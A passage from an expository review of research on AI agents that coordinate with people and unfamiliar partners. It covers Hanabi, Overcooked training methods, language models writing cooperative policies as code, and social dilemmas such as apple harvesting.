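The Off-Belief agent scored highest, although it used no human data. The small amount of data probably held back the second-placed method, since an agent trained with a cloned partner reached 22.59 when the clone had learned from the full collection. Behaviour cloning predicted human moves better than any other entry but had the lowest score. An agent can predict the usual move fairly well and still fail because it can't recover from an unusual one.

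Dizdarević and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from early 2025, which chose each move from a written description of the game. It averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 with the H-Group conventions in its instructions, over only 100 games. These scores apply only to that model and method. Newer models can instead write a whole policy as code, guided by human conventions.

The proxies can stand in for Hanab.live players who know the H-Group conventions, but they are a poor substitute for beginners or for groups of friends with their own habits. The two-player recordings average 23.1 points, compared with the 17 reported earlier for pairs on the site, and their lowest score is 1. They therefore appear to exclude games in which the team lost all its lives, which would show how people behave when cooperation fails.

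A proxy can respond to an unexpected move within a game because it has a memory of earlier moves. But nothing in its training would make it play like a person who has lost patience. Siu and colleagues doubt that models of human play capture how people change their effort or strategy when they lose trust in a partner.

### Team score as an objective

Hanabi is a favourable case for training on the team's score, because the rules define the score and all the players accept it. Even so, the score doesn't determine which conventions an agent learns. Other-Play and level-4 Off-Belief agents both average about 24.1 with copies of themselves, but with Clone Bot they average 8.55 and 16.76 respectively. The partners used in training, or the agent's assumptions about its partners, have to determine the conventions.

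Siu and colleagues propose adding other terms to the reward, such as penalties for moves that people will see as mistakes. This seems more promising than rewarding varied actions, because a program can identify many such mistakes from the rules and participants objected to them during play. The penalties could also lower scores, because some moves that look bad help later. They suggest removing even these moves from an agent's behaviour or explaining them to the human partner beforehand. They doubt that a single reward function will suit all kinds of teamwork, because every measurement predicted people's preferences only weakly, even in such a restricted game.

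If people's ratings replaced the score, the participant who scored 70 points with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot would get SmartBot as a partner. A designer has to decide how many points a more understandable partner is worth, and the answer may depend on how long the partnership lasts. Over time, people could learn an odd partner's habits or stop trying to cooperate with it. Siu's and Attig's experiments gave each person at most four games with an agent, too few to show which is more common.

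## Overcooked: training a partner for people

In the kitchen game Overcooked, two cooks act at the same time and can block each other's way, whereas Hanabi players take turns and can see what the other has done before acting. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked in 2019 to test how well agents work with people, and it became the usual benchmark for this.

The kitchen is a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it, such as by picking up an onion or putting one on a counter. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Unlike in a later version called OvercookedV2, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so the main unknown is what the partner will do next. Carroll and colleagues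 designed five layouts, each posing a different challenge.

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel around a ring and collide if they choose opposite directions |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
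| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the middle counter beats carrying them around it, but few would think of it at once |

### What a partner's mistake does to the score

In Carroll and colleagues' two game trees, a human's mistake gave the agent 7 points instead of 3 in the contest, but 1 instead of 8 in the team. The 3 was the least that the agent's choice could yield, and the 8 was the most. If the partner makes the mistake with probability q, the branch that the agent chose is worth

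8(1 − q) + 1q = 8 − 7q

This comes to 8 points with a perfect partner and 4.5 with one who errs half the time. The agent needs a realistic estimate of q to judge whether a less ambitious branch would be better. Self-play makes the estimate too low because a fully trained copy of the agent rarely errs.

### Training against a clone

Carroll and colleagues therefore trained an agent with a model of a human player. For each layout, they took three steps:

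1. They recorded people playing in pairs and kept 12 to 17 games.
2. They divided the recordings into two sets and trained a model on each by behaviour cloning. One model became the training partner. The other was the human proxy, which they kept for testing.
3. They put the training partner in the kitchen and used PPO to train an agent to score as highly as possible with it. The agent began in self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

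The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained other agents in self-play or in a population whose members all learned together. These agents scored very well with partners trained the same way, but with the human proxy they struggled to do as well as a clone. The agent trained against a clone did much better with the proxy. Relying on a model of the partner also carried a risk. A planning program did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it planned around one clone and played with the other.

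The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one of three agents. The agent trained against a clone scored highest in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than when the agents played with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that people adapt, which the proxy cannot do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The other is that the clones were poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two layouts where the trained agent had no clear lead.

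The reason the clone helped is also uncertain. The agent may have learned from it how people behave, or the clone may simply have been less predictable than a copy of the agent and so prepared it for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population had not helped. But they allowed that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn the same general habits as people, even in self-play.

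Later researchers changed the training partner, the kitchen or both. If J(x, y, k) is the expected return when agent x works with partner y in kitchen k, the main methods maximise these quantities:

| Method | Training partner | Kitchens | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a clone | A model of recorded players | One | J(x, clone, k) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | A fixed population of simulated agents | One | Average over y of J(x, y, k) |
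| GAMMA | A new partner for each game, generated from a style z | One | Average over z of J(x, y(z), k) |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | A copy of the agent | Many | Average over k of J(x, x, k) |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | A fixed population of simulated agents | Many | Average over y and k of J(x, y, k) |

### Many simulated partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that an agent needs varied partners, none of which has to be modelled on people. Recording people is expensive and can raise privacy concerns. People differ in skill as well as habits, and a simulated population can deliberately include beginners.

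Fictitious Co-Play starts with 32 agents that learn separately in self-play and differ only in their random starting points. The researchers save each agent three times: before any training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. They then freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to do well with them. Because the frozen versions no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. Agents from separate runs follow different conventions, and the early versions stand in for unskilled partners.

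When Strouse and colleagues left out the early versions and used only fully trained partners in training, average deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. Adding partners with different network designs to the full population made no difference. Carroll and colleagues' population may therefore have failed because its members all learned together and became alike, in which case variety could still be what matters.

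In the main experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. They delivered more soups on average with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other, including one trained against a clone, and they also preferred it as a partner. People spent much of the game standing still, which skilled self-play agents rarely encounter in a partner. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck.

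This comparison may slightly understate the value of human data. Strouse and colleagues made their clones from five recorded games per layout, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had, although they describe the results as comparable. Their own method also needs a known, fixed reward, a limit that more partners would not remove. They warn that the agent may be a poor partner if the reward poorly matches how people approach a task.

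### Generating partners

The more ways there are to do a task, the more simulated agents it takes to cover them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, propose GAMMA, a method that learns a model of partners in general and draws a new one for every training game. The model has two parts. An encoder reads a recorded game and summarises the player's style as a short list of numbers, z. A decoder predicts the player's next action from z and from what the player has seen and done so far. Training reduces the sum of two terms:

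error in predicting actions + β × distance between the encoder's z values and a standard normal distribution

The second term keeps the styles close together, so a z drawn at random usually decodes into a plausible player, perhaps one whose habits lie between those of two recorded players. The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both. If there are only a few human recordings, the researchers first train the model on simulated games and fine-tune it on the human ones. They then draw styles from around the average human z, so the agent trains less with partners unlike any person.

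Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder layout based on it, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the harder layout, an agent trained with GAMMA's model of the best simulated population scored 88, compared with 64 for an agent trained directly with that population. Since the population was the same, the improvement is good evidence that it helps to generate partners whose behavior falls between that of the simulated agents. The version that added human recordings scored highest in both layouts, beating the strongest existing method by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder layout.

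The same experiment reopened the dispute about human data, because training against a clone of human players was the best existing method in the harder layout, contrary to what Strouse and colleagues had found in the original five. One simulated population never used tomatoes, because the algorithm that built it avoided partners whose strategies could spoil each other's soup, and GAMMA's model of that population never used them either. Recordings of people can include strategies that a population's designers missed, which is probably the best argument for human data. But the evidence that human data matters more in complex tasks comes from only one additional layout.

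### A new kitchen for every game

An agent trained in one kitchen may be useless in another. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained in a single layout on 100 new ones. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored zero in all of them, as did agents trained with E3T, a strong self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions.

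Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, goes back to self-play but changes the kitchen for every game. A program takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random where the cooks can reach them, and may rotate the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers left the five original layouts out of training to use them as tests.

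The reason new kitchens should help with new partners is less obvious. In a single kitchen, a self-play agent can learn to go to the third square from the left and interact, and can count on its copy to make the matching move. That sequence fails in a kitchen where the pot is somewhere else. Across many kitchens, the agent does better to learn what the task requires and to keep out of its partner's way, which also helps with a stranger. Carroll and colleagues had raised this possibility.

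In the experiment with people, 40 participants played Coordination Ring and another 40 played Counter Circuit. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent had never trained in either layout. It scored higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T, all of which had trained in the layout they were tested in. But participants rated agents trained in varied kitchens above E3T, and they collided least with the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way and follows a person's lead may score less when that person has a poor plan.

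Further training in one layout improved the agent's cross-play there but made it worse in unfamiliar kitchens. A developer who knows exactly where an agent will work may therefore want to specialise it, though it would then do worse if the layout changed.

### Varying both

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, almost all of which vary only the partners. They found that varying only the environment is not enough either. In a small game where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation coped with new goal positions. When their partners were new as well, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variety.

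The choice of meeting place may explain this. Wherever the goals are, the agents need a convention for where to meet, as in the lever game with ten equal levers. Conventions also persisted among agents trained in varied kitchens. In one Counter Circuit situation, with the cook below the right-hand pot holding an onion, some of these agents moved left, while others turned to the pot.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, makes use of these differences. It first trains six agents separately in self-play across many kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains a new agent with this frozen population, again across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety, without good results. Zhang and colleagues added a second training objective, which is to predict the next state of the kitchen:

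quantity to maximise = average return − λ × prediction error

The agent has access to its own action, so predicting the next state well also requires predicting its partner's action. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction objective.

The network also learned to track how skilled its partner was. The researchers could tell from its internal activity whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. This affected what the agent did. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot one. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer right-hand pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a less skilled partner, it tended to fill the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

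Each of 73 participants played one game with each of six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating. Four of the other five agents had trained in the test layout but Cross-Environment Co-Play had not, which makes its result more impressive. However, the experiment did not include GAMMA or E3T, so it cannot show which method is best for a kitchen that the designers know in advance.

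The case for varying the layout during training is much stronger for unfamiliar kitchens, because agents trained on a single layout scored zero in 100 of them. But these kitchens were still fairly similar to the original five, since the generator reuses their walls, the soup always needs the same ingredients, and the goal is always a delivery. A household robot would meet new objects and new jobs as well as new layouts.

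### An onion on the counter

All these studies rank agents mainly by the team's score, which a person can raise by doing an idle partner's work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom*, therefore measure how much each cook's actions depend on the other's. They describe every action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. An action by one cook (the giver) and a later action by the other (the receiver) are interdependent if

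facts made true by the giver's action ⊆ facts required by the receiver's action

Suppose Ann puts an onion on the middle counter in Counter Circuit, which makes it true that there is an onion on the counter. Ben's next action is to pick it up, which requires that fact. The two actions count as constructive interdependence if they also meet two conditions:

- **The object reaches the goal.** The onion must end up in one of the soups that the team has to make.
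- **The object does not go in a circle.** Ann must not get the onion back in the same state, and Ben must not have held it in that state before.

If Ben puts the onion down again and Ann takes it back, the exchange is interdependent but not constructive.

The researchers tested Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods that use simulated populations. Their 36 participants were university students, five of whom took part only in a pilot. The experiment used Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything, and Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass things to each other.

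In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to cooperate, depending on the method, and Fictitious Co-Play agents ignored the most. In Forced Coordination, the agents ignored 37% to 41%. The team's score had a correlation of 0.81 with constructive interdependence in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, so a good score in Counter Circuit is poor evidence that the agent and the person worked together.

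Both results have caveats. The researchers count an attempt whenever a person does something that the agent could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter, but the person may only be freeing a hand for a dish. The high correlation in Forced Coordination is partly built into the measures, because every soup there requires the cooks to pass things across and so adds to both.

Testing with a scripted partner avoids the doubt about intentions. In Counter Circuit, the script only passed onions over the counter, leaving the agent to put them in the pot and serve the soup. Fictitious Co-Play and one other agent ignored every onion and scored zero. The other two ignored 76% and 89% of the onions. During training, the agents could score well by working alone, so they had little reason to learn what an onion on the counter might mean.

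Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding cooperation directly:

r = r_task + α · r_teaming

Here r_teaming measures constructive interdependence and α is 0.3. With this reward, three of the methods produced agents that cooperated more and more during training, whereas cooperation hardly increased with the original reward. Task scores were about the same with either reward.

The researchers call this experiment preliminary and report no test of the retrained agents with people. Task scores did not change, so the extra cooperation neither hurt the simulated teams nor helped them make more soup. It would be useful only if it helped the agents work better with people who try to cooperate, and an agent trained with rewards for passing onions might pass them even when a person would prefer to be left alone.

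### Twenty games with the same partner

Most experiments so far gave each person only a few short games with an agent, so they show little about how a partnership develops. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 games in Cramped Room with the same partner. The final sample included 23 people who played with a self-play agent and 18 pairs of people who played together.

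The pairs of people improved steadily, but teams of a person and an agent delivered about as many soups at the end as at the start. Over time, the people in these mixed teams made a larger share of the deliveries, instead of fetching onions and leaving the deliveries to the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez think people probably kept learning, but that this had little effect on the score because the agent could do most of the work alone.

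That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game, well above what a person and the agent delivered together, so the mixed pairs had room to improve. The agent's policy was fixed, so only the person could adapt. People may have learned to fit in with the agent without finding a better way for the two to work together. McDonald and Gonzalez present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, and one agent in one small kitchen is too little evidence to settle the question.

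### Partners who adapt to each other

Training an agent with another learning agent gives it a partner that adapts, as people do, but agents that learn together tend to develop private conventions. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a version of Overcooked with three salads. Each cook must contribute one ingredient, and both must choose the same salad without discussing it. A round consists of five games, so the partners can learn from earlier ones. Agents that had learned together succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with partners from other training runs.

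NestRL trains agents in levels and freezes each level before the next one starts:

- **Level 0** consists of hand-designed agents that follow fixed recipes and take no account of their partner.
- **Level 1** agents train with several level 0 agents. They learn to wait until they can see which salad their partner is making, and they commit to one after their partner in about 86% of games.
- **Level 2** is the finished agent. It trains with a set of level 1 agents, which wait for somebody else to choose, so it learns to choose first. It does so in about 80% of games, and when it leads, its partner follows in 84%.

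The method resembles the one Cui and colleagues used to train a series of policies for Hanabi. Biswas and colleagues prove that no private signals arise at any level if the level 0 agents use none and each new agent learns to play perfectly with every partner in its training set.

When paired with level 1 partners from separate training runs, NestRL succeeded in 82% of games. Five other network designs succeeded in 35% to 56% of games with their original training and 68% to 92% with nested training, so most of the benefit appears to come from the training method rather than the network design. However, the test favours nested training because the same procedure produced both the unfamiliar partners and the training partners.

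In a harder version, each partner could make only some of the salads, and the agent was not told which ones. NestRL's agent learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it while it watched the partner's reaction. It succeeded in 77% of games, while the other designs succeeded in 28% to 41% with their original training.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two rounds with NestRL and two with PACE, an earlier method that explores to identify its partner. The teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. The success rate rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it.

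This is the clearest sign in Overcooked that an agent and a person can improve together, although over only five games at a time. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nested training, because PACE had its original training. In simulation, PACE did as well as NestRL when it also had nested training.

NestRL's agent works well largely because it takes the lead, which is harmless when all three salads are worth the same. A person who wanted a particular salad might find this overbearing. The agent's reward would not reflect that, since any finished salad counts as a success. Biswas and colleagues leave for future work tasks in which the person has a private goal or preference.

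All these experiments also paired one person with one agent. Liang and colleagues chose pairs as a first step towards an assistant for a single person. They expect the amount of data required by current techniques to grow exponentially with the number of players. If each partner can have any of ten styles, an agent must prepare for ten cases with one partner and a hundred with two. Two people in the same kitchen would also adapt to each other, and could settle on a way of working before the agent had learned to follow either.

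## Policies written as code by language models

The Overcooked agents that people played with were all neural networks that had learned by trial and error. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues instead had language models write each policy as an ordinary computer program. Programs from separate runs worked well together in games where trained agents had failed with unfamiliar partners. One was a revised version of Overcooked, used because the original had turned out to be a poor test of coordination between unfamiliar partners.

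### Why Overcooked needed a second version

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked why agents from separate training runs do badly together in the five original kitchens. The agents might have incompatible conventions, or a partner with slightly different habits might lead them into situations they had never seen in training. For instance, some of Carroll and colleagues' agents stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters.

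The researchers let ten self-play agents play with one another and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then trained further with only its own copy, in games that started from the saved situations. In Counter Circuit, the average score with the other agents was 140 after this training, compared with 59 after ordinary self-play. In Forced Coordination it was 193 instead of 138, close to the 200 that agents scored with their own copies. Unfamiliar situations therefore caused most of the agents' difficulty with one another. The method would be hard to use with real strangers, because the saved situations came from games with the same agents that were later used as test partners.

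Overcooked V2 makes communication necessary. In the tests, each cook sees only two squares in every direction. The required dish changes at random after deliveries, and only one cook can see the display that shows it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a cook who guesses between two recipes averages zero. The six new layouts come in three pairs:

- **Grounded Coordination.** The informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, at a cost of 5 points.
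- **Demo Cook.** There is no button, but the informed cook can put the first ingredient in a shared pot as a demonstration.
- **Test-time Protocol Formation.** The informed cook can signal only by moving around or leaving things on counters. Both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out during the game what a signal means.

In the simpler Test-time layout, self-play agents scored 145 with their own copies but −81 with agents from other runs, a score equivalent to about four more wrong dishes than right ones per game. Starting from varied situations raised the score with agents from other runs only to −55. Other-Play, which shuffled the ingredients' labels, scored −3. Fictitious Co-Play scored 6, though with a population of only eight agents and their earlier versions.

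The two recipes in this layout are interchangeable, like the equal levers in the lever game, so a signal fixed in advance has no natural meaning. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the field needed new algorithms that adapt during play.

### How a language model writes a policy

Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. The procedure has five steps:

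1. The model receives the rules, a description of what each player can see and do, and an instruction to write a policy that will score well with independently written partners. It has no internet access and cannot read the game's source code.
2. It writes a program and tests it in self-play. Each player's part of the program can use only that player's own observations and memory.
3. It reads the scores, logs what it tried and why, and revises the program. It can stop early or continue for up to two hours.
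4. It keeps the version that it expects to do best with strangers, even if another version scored higher in self-play.
5. The researchers repeat this in six fresh sessions with differently worded prompts. They then pair the resulting programs for 1,024 games per pairing, without calling a language model during play.

The language model receives the reward as a number before it rewrites the program. Its weights stay frozen throughout, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

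The official scores came only from self-play, but models could also write their own test partners. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several for the simpler Test-time layout and found that some misread its signal. It then added a rule to change the signal when the other cook did nothing or chose the wrong ingredient, and checked that a partner working at half speed would not trigger the rule by mistake.

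The instruction to prepare for strangers mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves, but whose scores dropped more when they were paired with programs from other runs.

### Working with other runs

In each cell below, the first number is a policy's average score when paired with a copy of itself, and the second is its average score with policies from other runs of the same method. GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model.

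| Layout | Self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
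| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

The programs did far better with strangers on every layout. In the Grounded layouts, self-play agents still scored higher with their own copies, probably because a private signal let them avoid the penalty for using the button. Chirra and colleagues also tried GAMMA, the method that generates training partners, but it scored below 25 on every layout even with its own copy. It had barely learned the task, so its low cross-play scores are little evidence of how well it coordinates.

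Because the policies are code, people can read how they adapt. In one of Astra's programs for the simpler Test-time layout, the informed cook leaves a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the other cook puts in the pot. The informed cook reuses markers that led to the right dish and tries another if nothing happens. The other cook keeps an estimate of what each marker means. If the marker changes after cooking has started, the other cook treats the change as a correction and can set the unwanted dish aside.

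These rules cover only the cases the model wrote into them. One of Fable's cooks chooses among 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing. If the signals fit none of the other 16, the cook would be unable to interpret them.

The second new test was Yōkai, a card game in which players try to group cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two face-down cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint. Stopping early earns more points, but only if the cards are already grouped.

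Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) found in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* that methods with nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi lost many points in Yōkai when paired with unfamiliar partners. In the nine-card version with perfect memory, the best of these methods averaged 4.8 points across runs, while Astra's programs averaged 7.3.

### Learning to adapt from recordings

Another way to make an agent adaptive is to train a network on records of other agents adapting. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested this in Overcooked V2 with two in-context learners, networks that are supposed to adjust to a new partner from the history of play without changing their weights.

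The first, Algorithm Distillation, learns to predict each action in a record of an agent improving from random to skilled play with one teammate. It is meant to repeat this kind of improvement with a new teammate. The second, a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict what an expert would do, given some earlier play. Jing and colleagues trained both on about 150 million recorded steps with 80 teammates that had learned by reinforcement learning, then paired them with four families of hand-written teammates.

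On familiar layouts, the two methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and an agent acting at random averaged 7.4. The methods' best scores, around 40, came with teammates that could do nearly all the work themselves, and the random agent usually scored almost as much with them. With the least independent teammates in the wider Test-time layout, the two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored 0.0. The random agent probably completed no dishes there, so it avoided the penalty for wrong ones.

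Scores stayed flat as the agents played more games with the same teammate. Longer histories, larger networks and direct information about the teammate's actions did not fix this. Giving these networks a teammate's history is therefore not enough for them to learn how to use it, whereas the language models wrote explicit rules for interpreting it.

However, the two experiments are not directly comparable. Jing and colleagues used teammates that followed fixed scripts, while Chirra and colleagues paired their programs with programs from another run that were also written to work with strangers. How well the code policies would do with the scripted teammates is unknown.

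### Conventions as written instructions

Hanabi players often agree on conventions beforehand, without practising together. Chirra and colleagues copied this by giving the models a written guide to the basic (Level 1) H-Group conventions. The guide explains, for example, which card a player will normally discard next and how to save it with a hint. They then paired the programs with Will-Hanabi, a bot that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow these conventions.

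When paired with this bot, Fable's programs averaged 14.87 points without the guide and 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. With the guide, programs also learned the finesse, in which one hint gets two players to play a card each. In three-player games, Astra's programs completed none of the available finesses without the guide and 32% with it, compared with 48% for teams made up only of the bot.

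Weaker models could not always turn the guide into working code. Programs written by one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 13.82 in self-play without the guide and 1.54 with it.

The guide helped less with the human proxies, which are models trained on recorded games from Hanab.live. It raised the scores of two of the four strongest models and lowered those of the other two, including Fable. This may be because the recorded players used many conventions beyond Level 1.

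### Training a network towards the program's moves

The programs were still weaker than trained networks in ordinary Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of hints implies. A network with a memory can learn this from billions of steps of play, but it has no direct way to follow written conventions. Their hybrid method trains such a network in self-play with an additional term in its loss:

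hybrid loss = self-play loss + λ × imitation loss

imitation loss = average of −log π(program's move | player's history)

Here π(…) is the probability that the network assigns to the move the program would make in the same position. With λ at 0.2, the extra penalty is 0.14 if that probability is 50% and 0.60 if it is 5%. The network can still choose a different move if that improves the score enough. The human proxies were trained with a similar penalty, but with a model trained to imitate recorded players in place of the program.

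The table shows average scores in two-player games. High-entropy PPO is independent PPO with an added reward for keeping its choices varied.

| Policy | With a copy | With other runs | With the human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy PPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable's program, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
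| Fable's program, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid from Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Hybrid from Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy PPO scores almost as well with agents from its other training runs as it does with itself, but it scores only 4.41 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that uses human conventions. The hybrids do well with all four kinds of partner, and they score more with Will-Hanabi than the bot scores with itself. This advantage depends on the number of players. In five-player games, the hybrid from Astra's program averaged 20.03 with the bot, slightly less than the program alone.

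### Capability, shared knowledge or memory

General capability explains at least part of the result. Hayler and colleagues had earlier blamed language models' failures largely on a poor understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes, but they used older models that wrote each program in one attempt. When Chirra and colleagues asked Astra for a program in one attempt, without testing, the program still beat the cross-play scores of the best trained agents in nine of ten environments. Revision usually improved the scores, but weaker models did badly even with it. Luna's programs averaged 8 and 4 points in the two Test-time layouts when paired with programs from other runs.

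Programs may also work together because the models that wrote them learned from similar text. Two runs of one model may both associate a marker on the left with the first recipe. Programs written by different models also coordinated better than separate runs of the earlier methods, but this doesn't rule out shared knowledge, because the models' training data probably overlap a great deal. Chirra and colleagues accept that such knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on a common understanding of actions. Shared knowledge is an advantage for a program that will work with people, as long as those people have the same associations.

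The models may simply have memorized the benchmarks. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking them about Overcooked V2. Astra could not name any of the six layouts and scored zero on questions about their coordination problems, yet its programs beat every earlier method. Fable named all six, but no model could redraw a layout exactly. The test is imperfect because a model may use knowledge when writing code that it fails to recall when asked.

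The researchers also designed two new layouts, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. On these, Fable's programs averaged 64 and 75 points when paired with programs from other runs, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents. This is good evidence that the programs did not rely on memorised layouts, although the game's rules and ingredients were unchanged.

Memory is harder to rule out in Hanabi. Without the guide, the models could explain most of the H-Group conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the points on a recall test. Fable's score of 14.87 with Will-Hanabi without the guide may therefore reflect some knowledge of the conventions. The improvement to 20.25 shows the effect of supplying the guide, which may be smaller than the full value of knowing the conventions.

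### Partners still missing

No live person played with any of these programs, and Chirra and colleagues explicitly decline to treat their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in real-world settings. The closest evidence is a comparison in Yōkai. Fable's programs averaged 6.9 points with each other in the nine-card version with imperfect memory, while pairs of people had averaged 5.7 over 25 games. This comparison doesn't measure how well a program plays with a person.

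Will-Hanabi always follows its conventions, but a person may forget or misunderstand one. Some programs have rules that could help with such mistakes. One that Fable wrote without the guide gives less weight to its interpretation of its partner's hints after one failed play, and uses only their literal content after two. An experiment with beginners could test whether the program stops interpreting hints too soon when its partner is still learning.

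## Diplomacy: partners with partly opposed interests

The partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share one score. When each agent has its own reward, a group can do badly even though every member plays well for itself. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

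Real dilemmas usually unfold over many steps. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats cooperation as a property of a whole policy, not of a single action. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides these dilemmas into public goods dilemmas, in which individuals must give something up to provide a resource that everyone can use, and commons dilemmas, in which they use up a resource that everyone shares.

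### Apples that stop growing back

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a commons dilemma in which agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts. Each agent learns independently by Q-learning and earns reward only for the apples it collects.

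Suppose that picking one more apple now means three fewer apples grow later, a loss shared equally by all agents. An agent alone on the map gains one apple and loses three, so it should wait. If there are twelve agents, the one that picks the apple loses only a quarter of an apple in return, so it should pick, even though the group loses two apples on balance. Waiting would not help it much, because another agent would probably take the apple.

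In the experiment, a single agent learned to harvest sustainably. Agents in a group at first moved at random and left plenty of apples, so more could grow. After about 900 games, they were so good at finding apples that they began to empty the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as when they moved at random.

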